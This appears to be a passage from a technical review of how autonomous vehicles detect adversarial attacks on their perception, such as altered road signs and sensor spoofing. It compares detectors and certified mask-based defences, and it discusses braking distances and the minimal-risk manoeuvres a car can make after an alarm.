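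Xu and colleagues tested these rules with the Apollo driving software in the CARLA simulator. In one test, a false drift of 0.2 metres per frame made the car steer right to correct its position, and it hit a roadside obstacle. PhyScout's error rose to 132, above the threshold of 40. PhyScout detected all the simulated types of attack in under 100 milliseconds without a graphics processor.

The test conditions were favourable, however. Xu and colleagues put false values directly into the driving software, and they chose the thresholds by comparing normal runs with runs under the attacks they wanted to detect. They acknowledge that a physical object in front of the camera could change the points. They also exclude heavy fog and very dim light, in which the camera is a poor check.

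Cross-checking sensors becomes less effective as the attacker controls more of them. When attackers used the largest patch, PercepGuard detected 99.4% of adaptive attacks on the camera alone, 97.9% of those on the camera and lidar, 85.3% of those on the camera and speed sensor, and 72.7% of those on all three. Man and colleagues consider coordinated attacks on several sensors very difficult, partly because attacking the speed sensor requires equipment within a few centimetres of the vehicle.

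Comparing sensors doesn't help much against a sticker on a road sign. Lidar and radar may confirm that a sign is there, but they are poorly suited to reading what is printed on it. A second camera would capture the same sticker and could produce the same error.

### Does the object fit its surroundings?

Context is more useful for detecting attacks on signs. Man and colleagues describe earlier work that checks whether a sign's colour, text and shape match its label. A stop sign has eight sides and an "end of speed limit" sign is round, so a stop sign altered to be read as "end of speed limit" would fail the check, even if the car had misread it from the first frame. The check could miss a sticker that turned a 30 limit into an 80, because both signs have the same shape and colours.

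A detector can also compare the camera's output with a map. If the map shows a stop sign at the junction and the camera reports something else, the detector can raise an alarm at once, although a car with such a map could also just obey the mapped sign. The check cannot protect a temporary sign that is missing from the map, and it would cause a false alarm wherever the highway authority had replaced a sign since the last update. Man and colleagues list maps among the extra information that PercepGuard could use, but they tested only speeds.

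Other detectors check whether the objects in a scene belong together. One of them, SCEME, learns which objects and backgrounds usually occur together in single images. It cannot easily distinguish a pedestrian crossing in front of a stationary car from a vehicle ahead that the perception system has mislabelled as a pedestrian, since in both cases a "person" is detected in the middle of the road. Man and colleagues fed SCEME's description of each scene into a network that follows it over five frames. The combined system detected 98% of 200 attacked sequences, with false alarms on 3% of clean ones.

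*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines several kinds of consistency reasoning to detect wrong labels. Yu and colleagues tested the system on datasets and in real driving, and report that it withstands adaptive attacks. The system also corrects the labels. When a correction is right, the vehicle meets even a requirement for correct perception and does not need to stop.

Language models could make such reasoning more flexible, because nobody has to write a rule for each contradiction. In another of the 2024 case studies, the language-model agent handled an attack that relabelled the vehicle in front as a stop sign. These case studies show that the method can work, but they do not measure how often it works or how often it raises a false alarm on an unusual but genuine scene.

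### Does the input look normal?

The last family of detectors needs no second source of information. These detectors learn what clean inputs look like, either in the image or in the network's internal activations, and raise an alarm when an input differs too much from them.

Activation-based detectors can miss attacks that produce normal internal activity. NIC, which Man and colleagues used for comparison, learns the patterns of activity that normally accompany each label. It could not detect attacks that displayed an ordinary photograph of a person on the back of a car, because such a photograph produces normal activity for the label "person". NIC was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was designed for classifying whole images. In tests by Kaur and colleagues, a detector that measures how far activations lie from those of clean images flagged 83.7% of single frames with altered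 stop signs, but only 34% with altered yield signs.

Abrar (2023), in *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, models normal behaviour over time. Abrar blinded the depth camera of a small autonomous test vehicle and used the recordings to validate a detector based on the physics of the vehicle's movement. Blinding a sensor is conspicuous, though, and a detector that catches it may still miss a sticker attack that leaves the vehicle moving normally.

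*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent detector for end-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking or a planned path. Such systems may not produce the boxes and labels that PercepGuard needs, so AD² works on the camera images themselves. A small neural network takes images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments and is trained to check whether the views agree with one another and whether the scene changes naturally.

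Sahu and colleagues tested AD² in CARLA against blurred images, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and digitally inserted ghost objects. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each on a graphics processor. The test route differed from the training route, but the three attacks were the same. An older detector scored 98.1% on the same samples, which suggests that the attacks were easy to recognise for a network that had trained on them. A method that learns only from clean images partly separated the blurred images from normal driving but could not distinguish the other two attacks. AD²'s perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it would detect attacks it has never seen.

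The same study shows how detectors that take a majority vote over several frames can miss brief attacks. On one simulated route of about 1.1 kilometres, blurring one frame in eleven cut a driving system's score from 100 to 36. A ten-frame majority vote would include at most one suspicious frame, so it would never raise an alarm. AD² compares each new frame with the previous one, so it can respond to a single bad frame, but without a vote to filter out false alarms.

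### Comparing the results

The table gives the main results. A dash means there is no corresponding figure here, and the last column gives the reason a row is hard to compare with the others. Only the first two rows use the same unit and the same kind of attack, but they use different data.

| Detector and tester | Attacks detected | False alarms | Time needed | Adaptive attacks | Limit on comparison |
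|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard on driving videos, Man and colleagues | 85.7–98.7% of tracks | 5% of tracks | Five frames | Yes | Digitally added patches |
| PercepGuard with speeds, Man and colleagues | 99.4% of tracks | About 8% of tracks | – | Yes | Simulated driving |
| PercepGuard on real vehicles, Man and colleagues | 43 of 45 attacks | – | – | Some | Few attacks, at close range |
| PercepGuard, *FlyTrap* | 2.8% | – | Ten frames | Yes | Target following, not driving |
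| 3D-TC2, *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* | 98% success, 91% recall | – | About 24 ms per check | – | False lidar objects only |
| VisionGuard* with a ten-frame vote, Kaur and colleagues | 99.8% of frames | 11.4% of frames | 18 ms per frame, plus the vote | No | Frames, stop signs only |
| PhyScout, Xu and colleagues | All simulated types | – | Under 100 ms | – | False values put into software |
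| AD², Sahu and colleagues | 100% of samples | 0 of 1,780 samples | 0.16 ms per sample | No | Trained on the same attacks |

The times also measure different things. AD² takes 0.16 milliseconds to process one sample, whereas PercepGuard must observe five frames before it can decide. For a car approaching a junction, the relevant delay includes both computing and observation time, plus the time before the sign is close enough for the detector to work.

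### What the evidence lacks

Researchers have tested these detectors on very little ordinary driving. The 200 BDD100K test videos last just over two hours. AD²'s clean test samples cover about half an hour of simulated driving, and Kaur and colleagues' clean sign videos total a few minutes at most. AD² raised no false alarms in its 1,780 clean samples, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.17%, or one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 samples a second. Man and colleagues simulated about 55 hours of driving, but a simulator is unlikely to reproduce all the dirt, glare and odd objects that could set off a detector on a real road.

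False-alarm rates also change with the data, so a manufacturer could not assume that a rate measured in one city would hold in another. For one sign classifier, Kaur and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged 4% of clean images in their tuning set, but it flagged 14% of clean frames in their own videos. When Man and colleagues trained PercepGuard in the simulator and tested it on real driving videos, false alarms rose to 17% of tracks.

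Physical tests at traffic speed are scarce too. The sign videos averaged 12 seconds and began about 15 metres from the sign, so the camera approached at walking pace or slower. PercepGuard's physical attacks used following distances of one to ten metres. Neither test shows whether a detector can recognise an altered sign from 50 metres away at 30 mph, when an alarm would still be useful.

Adaptive attacks are the most serious gap. Sahu and colleagues assume the attacker does not know about the detector, arguing that precise acoustic or electromagnetic interference would be hard to produce on the road. That assumption is reasonable for those attacks but not for a printed sticker, which an attacker can refine at home and test on a copy of the detector. PercepGuard did well against the adaptive attacks its own designers tried, but caught only 2.8% of those in *FlyTrap*. Kaur and colleagues did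 not test VisionGuard* against adaptive attacks, so its 99.8% may hold up just as poorly against them.

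## Is detecting an attack easier than perceiving correctly?

When attackers know about the detector, a correct-or-alarm requirement is usually only modestly easier to meet than a correct-perception requirement, and much of that advantage disappears if false alarms count as failures. Detection seems easier because it only requires judging whether something is wrong, while reading a sign requires choosing one label out of dozens.

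### Ten detectors and the attacks designed for them

By 2017 researchers had mostly failed to build image classifiers that resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Several groups turned to detecting such inputs instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-evaluated ten of these detectors on two standard sets of small images, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's colour photographs. Some of their simulated attackers did not know that a detector existed, some knew its design but not its trained parameters, and some knew both.

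One of the detectors was a second neural network trained to recognise altered images. It caught 98% of attacks on digits when the attacker ignored it. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra label for "adversarial", and searched for images that this function would label as the wrong digit rather than as adversarial. The search succeeded every time, and the images needed only slightly more alteration than before.

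Carlini and Wagner beat all ten detectors they tested when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. The most resistant detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and raised an alarm if the answers varied. It caught 60% of the images from their first tailored attack, so testing with that attack alone would have suggested that the detector mostly worked. A second attack, designed to fool many random versions of the network at once, succeeded 98% of the time. On photographs, it needed changes about five times larger than an attack on an undefended network, but they were still invisible to a person.

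Later evaluations found much the same. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes an improved search for attacks that works on the classifier and the detector separately, so that progress against one does not undo progress against the other. Four leading detection defences fell to 0% accuracy and detected none of the attacks. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) reports that most existing defences that clean up an image to remove the effect of a patch were easily broken. A review in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a decade in which adaptive attacks repeatedly broke new defences, including all thirteen in one evaluation of work from 2018 to 2020.

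Researchers now test detectors more strictly. *GraphRectify* (2026) and *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) both propose new detectors and test them against attacks aimed at the classifier and the detector together. *A Few Large Shifts* counts an attack as successful only if the classifier errs and the detector misses the attack, which is a silent failure. But such a test is only as good as the attack the designers devise. PercepGuard, for example, passed its designers' adaptive tests but missed almost all the attacks in *FlyTrap*.

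### How to turn a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect these failures. Suppose *d* measures the distance between two images, such as the largest change to any one colour value. Tramèr calls a detector robust to changes of up to size *ε* on a clean image *x* if it labels *x* correctly without raising an alarm, and if it either labels correctly or raises an alarm for each image within distance *ε* of *x*. This is the correct-or-alarm requirement for a single image, except that a false alarm on the clean image also counts as a failure.

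Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust to changes of size *ε*/2. Suppose an attacker changes a clean image *x* of a stop sign by at most *ε*/2 to produce *x̂*. The classifier runs the detector on *x̂*. If the detector accepts *x̂*, its label is correct, because *x̂* is within *ε* of *x*. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches all images within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image.

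The search must succeed, because the clean image *x* lies within *ε*/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image *x′* first, but the label is still correct, because

*d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε*

and the detector mislabels nothing that it accepts within *ε* of *x*. The classifier therefore handles at least as large a share of images as the detector did, against attacks half the size.

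Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit twice, the receiver can tell that one copy has flipped but not which one. With three copies, the receiver can correct the flip by taking the majority value. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct about half as many.

Nobody could run the search in practice. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move by up to four levels in either direction, the number of candidate images has more than 2,900 digits. A neural network's output also varies too irregularly for any known shortcut to guarantee success.

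Conversely, a classifier robust to *ε*/2 can be converted into a detector robust to *ε*. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within *ε*/2 of it. This also requires an infeasible search, and the detector raises a false alarm on every clean image that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly.

Detection is therefore easier by a factor of two in attack size, if computing time is ignored, but the gain in accuracy can be small. Among the certified defences for CIFAR-10 that Tramèr compared, a detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% against pixel changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, compared with 33% for a classifier. Against changes of up to 4 levels, the classifier's guaranteed accuracy was 39%, close to the detector's 37% at 8 levels, as the theorem would suggest.

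### What a very good detector would imply

The constructed classifier needs a lot of computing power to run, but no training data beyond what the detector used. According to Tramèr, the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. If so, when a detector is claimed to perform far better than one would expect from the theorem, either the claim is wrong or it implies a breakthrough in classification as well.

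Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy for its detector on CIFAR-10 at a certain attack size, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that size. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks. Another used adaptive attacks, but claimed to detect changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could replace one genuine digit with another, and the resulting image would contain no trace of an attack to detect.

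An assessor could apply the same check to a manufacturer's claim by halving the attack size and looking up the best classifier at that size. The check cannot prove a claim false, since someone might yet find a way to turn computing power into robustness. It also needs an attack whose size can be measured as a distance, which is hard to do for a sticker on a stop sign.

### Counting stickers

A sticker changes only a few pixels, but by as much as the attacker likes. Researchers usually measure the change by the area the sticker covers, but Tramèr points out that this is not a distance in the mathematical sense. One sticker on the left of a sign turns image A into image B, and another on the right turns B into C, but no single sticker of that size turns A into C. The step in the proof that adds two distances therefore fails.

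Tramèr leaves patches as an open problem, but his theorem holds for any distance, including the smallest number of fixed-size stickers that turns one image into another. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, as the proof requires. A detector robust to any two stickers therefore yields a classifier robust to any one, again by an impractical search. For stickers, however, practical methods with guarantees exist for both detection and correct classification, so their drawbacks can be compared directly.

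### Certified detection with masks

Almost all effective certified patch detectors work by masking parts of the image, according to *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025). The detector covers one region after another with a blank square and classifies the image each time. The squares are large enough, and close enough together, that at least one completely covers any patch of the stated size, wherever it is. The simplest rule, which *MRCert* (2026) sets out, is to raise an alarm if any masked image gets a different label from the unmasked one.

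Suppose the classifier labels a clean stop sign correctly under every mask, and an attacker then adds a sticker. One of the masks hides the sticker completely, so that masked image contains nothing from the attacker and still gets the label "stop sign". If the car reads the unmasked sign as "end of speed limit", the two labels disagree and the detector raises an alarm. The attacker can avoid the alarm only by leaving every label as "stop sign", in which case the attack has failed. The proof holds whatever is printed on the sticker and however much the attacker knows.

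*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020), an early version, tolerates some disagreement because a mask can also confuse the classifier on a clean image. For a 5-by-5-pixel sticker, it moves a 7-by-7 mask across the image one pixel at a time, so the mask always hides the sticker at a block of nine neighbouring positions. Each block of nine votes for a label if the classifier's average confidence in that label, leaving out the lowest score, passes a threshold. Otherwise it abstains. The detector raises an alarm if blocks vote for different labels. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but more abstentions, which an attacker can exploit by placing the sticker where the only block that hides it abstains.

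### The same masks can recover the correct label

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses masks to find the correct label instead of raising an alarm. If the masked images get different labels, the method adds every possible second mask to each image that got a minority label. If the first mask hid the sticker, all the two-mask images get the correct label. If it did not, one of the second masks hides the sticker and restores the correct label, so the two-mask images cannot all get the same wrong label. The method returns a minority label if all the two-mask images made from its image get that label too, and the majority label if no minority label passes this test.

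This guarantee requires the classifier to be right under every pair of masks, whereas simple certified detection only requires it to be right under each mask on its own. With 36 masks, that means checking 666 combinations instead of 36.

The table compares the two guarantees. Attack-free accuracy is the share of clean images that a method labels correctly without an alarm, so false alarms reduce it. The certified share is the percentage of test images for which the guarantee holds against every sticker of the stated size.

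| Images and sticker size | Method | Guarantee | Attack-free accuracy | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% of image | Minority Reports, fewest false alarms | Correct or alarm | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | Minority Reports, intermediate | Correct or alarm | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | Minority Reports, most certified | Correct or alarm | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | PatchCleanser | Correct | 98.7% | 89.1% |
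| ImageNet, 2% | Minority Reports, accuracy matched to PatchCleanser | Correct or alarm | About 84% | About 60% |
| ImageNet, 2% | Minority Reports, most certified | Correct or alarm | – | 74.3% |
| ImageNet, 2% | PatchCleanser | Correct | 83.9% | 62.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the network inside Minority Reports labelled 92.5% of clean images correctly on its own. The whole system labelled 78.8% correctly at the setting that certified the most images. False alarms probably account for most of this loss of about one clean image in seven. PatchCleanser had better figures on CIFAR-10 but used a much stronger network, so those figures do not show that recovering the label is easier than detecting an attack.

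The comparison on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, is fairer because Xiang and colleagues ran both methods with the same masks. At about 84% attack-free accuracy, both certified about 60% of images, so detection had no advantage. The detector could certify up to 74.3%, but only with lower attack-free accuracy. When a mask hides something important in a clean image, a detector must either raise a false alarm or tolerate the disagreement, which could let attacks go undetected. PatchCleanser can often settle the disagreement with its second round of masks.

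Detection can be guaranteed on more images than correct labelling when there are two stickers. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, the classifier labelled 68.2% correctly under every pair of masks. For those images, this guarantees the correct label against one sticker covering 1% of the image, and it guarantees detection of two such stickers because some pair of masks hides both. To guarantee the correct label against two stickers, Xiang and colleagues had to check combinations of four masks, and the share fell to 45.8%, 22 percentage points lower than for detection. However, a detector that alarmed at any disagreement would accept only the same 68.2% of clean images, whereas PatchCleanser labelled 83.8% correctly.

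Both guarantees have practical limits. The designer must assume a maximum sticker size, and the proof does not cover anything larger. The certified share is measured on a labelled test set, so it does not guarantee the result for any particular sign on the road. PatchCleanser is also slow. Its most accurate setting took 672 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels nine metres. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of ImageNet images. Faster hardware and parallel processing would help. A detector also saves time by skipping the second round, which takes longest during an attack.

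### Road signs are harder to certify

A mask that hides a sticker can also hide the part of a sign needed to read it. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 images of German road signs. The sticker covered 2.4% of the image, equivalent to about a 12-centimetre square on a 75-centimetre sign that fills the frame. With normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified between 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. With the smaller of the two networks, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask covers the digits.

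Certified detection would have had the same problem. The smaller network classified 97.9% of unmasked signs correctly, but with any one of the four central masks applied, it misclassified 50–59% of signs. A detector that raised an alarm at any disagreement would therefore have flagged more than half of all clean signs.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on partly masked signs. The better network's certified share rose to 60.0%, and with the defence running it classified 93.7% of clean signs correctly. Certified detection with that network would cover at least 60% of sign images, because a network that classifies a sign correctly under every pair of masks also does so under each mask alone. But up to 40% of sign images would have no guarantee. The tests also used digital patches on still images rather than printed stickers on a street.

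### Extra information

Tramèr's theorem compares a detector and a classifier that receive the same input. A vehicle's detector may also have a map, a lidar or the previous second of video, which can make detection much easier. But this extra information can help perception too. For example, a sign's eight sides show both that "end of speed limit" is wrong and that "stop sign" is right.

Detecting an attack is clearly easier than perceiving correctly when the extra source can contradict the camera but cannot replace it. If two sensors disagree and either could be at fault, the vehicle can detect the error but cannot determine which reading is correct, like the receiver that gets every bit twice. It needs one other independent source to detect a single deceived sensor, and two to outvote it. The gap is even larger when an attack destroys information. The detector by Sahu and colleagues can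 flag a blurred camera image, but no classifier can read a sign that the blur has erased. A sticker attack, by contrast, usually leaves enough of the sign for a person to read.

### Physical limits on the attacker

The proofs assume the attacker can choose every pixel within the stated limits, but a real attacker has to print a sticker that works from changing distances and angles. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much this matters. They printed full-size stop signs with published attacks on them, filmed each at several distances between 45 and 4 metres, and recorded how often four object detectors recognised the sign. They then simulated a car with those recognition rates driving at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

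The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of cases overall, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign, because they were weak at the distances where the car had to detect it. With one of them, the object detector still recognised the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, and the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph. By then its tracking software had already registered the sign. The car's ordinary perception was enough without an attack detector.

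That result depends on hard braking. Stopping from 30 mph in 15 metres takes about 6 metres per second squared. At the EU regulation's target of 4 metres per second squared, the car would need about 22 metres. Between 20 and 25 metres, the same attack cut recognition from 80.1% of frames to 38.2%. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for braking distances and how large the sign appears as the car approaches, the violation rate rose by around 70%. Physical limits help a car perceive correctly as much as they help it detect an attack, and they protect less against an attacker who has studied the car.

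### How much easier?

Detection is much easier than correct perception if the attacker does not know about the detector, can only damage the image conspicuously, or cannot interfere with an independent sensor that the detector uses. It is easier by about a factor of two if the attacker knows the detector and can make any change up to a fixed size, or place any set of stickers up to a fixed number. In the ImageNet test, detection had no advantage against a single sticker at equal attack-free accuracy, but it had an advantage of about 12 percentage points if the designer accepted more false alarms.

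A regulator who chose the correct-or-alarm requirement only because it seemed easier to meet would therefore gain little against a well-informed attacker with a printer, unless the vehicle could also check the sign independently, for example against a map.

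## What can a vehicle safely do once it distrusts its perception?

After an alarm, a vehicle can respond safely only if some of its perception is still reliable, even if the response is just to brake. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that a stop made without analysing the surroundings may end safely, but any other manoeuvre may too, so such a stop does not count as a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

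### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers classify systems by what they do after a failure. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state and stops working, like a lift that halts when its cable goes slack. A fail-degraded system keeps working at reduced performance, like a car that limits itself to 30 km/h after losing a sensor. A fail-operational system keeps working normally, usually because a backup takes over.

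Unlike a lift, a car on a motorway cannot halt almost at once. Even a car with a fail-safe design therefore needs its brakes, usually its steering, and some of its perception to keep working until it has stopped.

Backups that protect against faults may not protect against attacks, because a sticker that fools one camera may also fool a second. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, recommend backups of different designs, so that one cause cannot disable them all. They cite the nuclear industry, which found that adding emergency generators was not enough and that they also had to differ in design.

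### How much road a stop needs

If a car travels at speed *v*, the detector has a latency of *L*, and the car then brakes at a steady rate *b*, the car covers a distance of

*D = vL + v²/(2b)*

before it stops. At 4 metres per second squared, the EU's target for these manoeuvres, braking takes 24 metres and 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h. From 130 km/h it takes 163 metres and 9 seconds. Each second of latency adds 14 metres at 50 km/h and 36 metres at 130 km/h.

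The table applies this to five attacks, with invented distances and the same braking rate.

| Attack | Speed | Room available | Time left for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign, detectable from 50 m | 50 km/h | 50 m | 1.9 seconds |
| Altered stop sign, detectable only from 15 m | 50 km/h | 15 m | None: the car crosses the line at 31 km/h |
| Parked car hidden from the camera, found by lidar at 100 m | 130 km/h | 100 m | None: the car hits it at 81 km/h |
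| Moving car ahead hidden from the camera | 130 km/h | 72 m gap | 2 seconds, if both cars brake equally hard |
| Sticker that raises a speed limit | Any | No fixed limit | Several seconds or more |

The moving car ahead leaves more time to react than the parked one because it also needs distance to stop. Two cars that brake equally hard from the same speed need the same stopping distance, so the gap only has to cover how far the car behind travels during the latency. But if the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 81 metres, and the car behind hits it even if the alarm is immediate. Avoiding the crash would then require harder braking than the target.

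A late alarm is still useful for an altered speed-limit sign, since the car can slow down after passing it. Attacks on steering can leave much less time. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, a false drift of 0.2 metres per frame made the car steer off course. A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so if it fully corrected for that drift, it would start to leave the lane within five frames. It could not stop in that time, so it would first have to ignore the false position and steer by something else, such as the lane markings.

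### From slowing down to handing over

The mildest response is to slow down and leave more room. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h first detects a possible attack 50 metres from the altered stop sign, but the evidence is too weak to raise an alarm. If the car brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared until it reaches 30 km/h, it has about 4 seconds in total, instead of 1.9, before it must commit to stopping at the line. This requires only a reliable speed measurement, working brakes and enough room behind. A false alarm at this stage delays the car by a few seconds, so it can respond to weaker evidence than it would need for a full stop. But slowing down does not correct the misreading, so the car may still run the stop sign at 30 km/h.

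Jafari Tafti and Bond (2024) describe a graded response in a US patent application. Their method uses data from several sensors and a map to look for regions around the vehicle that may be under attack. It changes the planned motion when the estimated probability of an attack passes a threshold. A patent application does not have to show how well the invention works on the road.

The car can also discard whatever it distrusts. Discarding a whole sensor can mean losing important information, because sensors rarely duplicate one another. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes this as incomplete redundancy, in which each sensor preserves a different part of the perception the vehicle needs. At the junction, a car that ignored its camera would lose the only sensor that can read signs and traffic lights. Losing a sensor can also leave the car with too little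 information about one area, such as the lane to its left.

The car also can't count on its other sensors to cancel out a bad one that it keeps using. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated faults such as raindrops on a camera lens and a lidar knocked out of position. The faults caused safety violations in Apollo, a driving system that combines camera and lidar data, and more than 60% of the violations could be reproduced with a real vehicle. The study tested faults rather than attacks, but false readings that an attacker has designed to be convincing are unlikely to be easier to cancel out.

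Discarding only the suspect label is often better. A car that no longer trusts the label "end of speed limit" can still detect that the sign has eight sides, so it can take the most cautious plausible reading, a stop sign, and stop at the line. To drivers behind, this looks like ordinary driving. It works only if the detector has correctly identified which object is suspect and the car still perceives the lane and the traffic correctly. Discarding a suspect obstacle is more dangerous, because the supposed phantom may be a real pedestrian. If two sensors disagree and the car cannot tell which is right, the cautious choice is to brake for anything either one reports.

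When a driver is on standby, as under UN Regulation 157, the car can hand control to them. At 50 km/h, a car travels 69 metres if the driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the scene, which takes it well past a stop line 50 metres away. The car must therefore slow down during the handover, which requires perception that is good enough for those few seconds.

Drivers also need to be told that something is wrong. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, altered live camera images to make a driver-assistance system accelerate towards the car in front. In tests with a simulated driver and automatic emergency braking, the attack still succeeded 82.6% of the time. It was designed to go unnoticed, so the result suggests that drivers are a weak safeguard without an attack alarm, though they might do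 much better with a clear one.

### The manoeuvres in ISO 23793

If none of these responses is enough, the car has to make a minimal-risk manoeuvre. ISO 23793-1, described in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), classifies these manoeuvres and sets minimum requirements and tests for the two simplest. The original proposal, in BSI's *Intelligent transport systems*, listed five types. The last column below adds what a vehicle would have to trust to carry out each one.

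| Manoeuvre | Control used | What must still be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Braking only | Speed, brakes and detection of obstacles ahead |
| Stop in the current lane | Braking and steering | The above, plus the position of the lane |
| Stop in an adjacent lane | Braking and steering | The above, plus traffic beside and behind |
| Stop on the shoulder | Braking and steering | The above, plus the position of the shoulder and whether it is empty |
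| Stop in a parking lane | Braking and steering | As for the shoulder, plus a free space |

The published standard groups the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It specifies the straight stop as type 1 and the in-lane stop as type 2. The shoulder stop is now type 3, and its requirements are still in a committee draft of Part 2, according to ISO.

The safest places to stop are often the hardest to reach when perception is impaired. Kröger and Brettin write that stopping on the shoulder usually carries the least risk, especially on a motorway, whereas stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe. But to reach the shoulder, the car must detect what is beside and behind it, and false lidar signals could corrupt that information. A car that cannot rely on this information may have to stop in its lane, but Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026)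 warn in *When Stopping Fails* that such stops can obstruct traffic and emergency services.

A straight stop requires the least perception but only works where the road is nearly straight. A car that brakes in a straight line from 130 km/h on a bend with a one-kilometre radius ends up about 13 metres to the side of its original path. From 50 km/h on a bend with a 100-metre radius, it ends up about 3 metres to the side, far enough to put it in the next lane or on the pavement.

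A vehicle need not keep to the manoeuvre it first chooses. The final draft that ISO circulated in 2024 has a section on changing from one type of manoeuvre to another, so a car could begin braking in its lane and then move to the shoulder if it found that its side sensors were reliable.

The standard does not cover how to detect failures or decide when to start a manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30, including unreliable sensor information and incorrect road markings or signals. An attack could fit under either heading. The two also suggest that a vehicle should perhaps not drive at all where a minimal-risk manoeuvre would leave it in an unacceptable position. For example, a manufacturer could exclude roads with fast traffic and no shoulder from the operational design domain.

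### A separate channel for obstacles and braking

A vehicle can have a simpler second system ready to take over, instead of working out which parts of its perception survived an attack. This is the idea behind Simplex, an established design for control systems in which a complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine and a simpler one that engineers can verify takes over when safety requires it.

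*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to obstacle detection. Apollo drives the car, while a separate safety layer detects obstacles in the lidar data with a geometric algorithm instead of a neural network. The algorithm follows each vertical column of lidar points up from the ground and marks an obstacle where the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees. If Apollo has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before it can stop, the safety layer applies the brakes.

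The safety layer does not need to know what the obstacle is. Bansal and colleagues argue that to avoid a collision, a car needs only the distance to the obstacle and the line on the road that it must not cross. Because the algorithm is simple, they could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the lidar to detect it at a given distance. From this they derived a maximum safe speed,

*v = √[(aL)² + 2aD] − aL*

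where *a* is the hardest safe braking, *L* the worst computing delay and *D* the distance available for stopping. For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, braking at 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. These figures imply a stopping distance of about 21 metres. With braking at 4 metres per second squared, the limit would be only about 47 km/h. The 64 km/h guarantee therefore relies on an emergency stop, which increases the risk from traffic behind.

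Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, the automatic evaluation counted 7,402 as correctly detected. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the dataset and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had detected in two pieces. They concluded that the algorithm had missed none of the obstacles. That conclusion depends partly on the designers' own judgement, and all the scenes were recorded in clear weather.

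They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle from 10 to 100 metres away. In some runs they deleted the vehicle from Apollo's output to imitate a missed detection. Below 17.71 metres per second, the outcomes of those runs matched the best case, in which the car braked from the first moment. Above that speed, those runs had more collisions than the best case.

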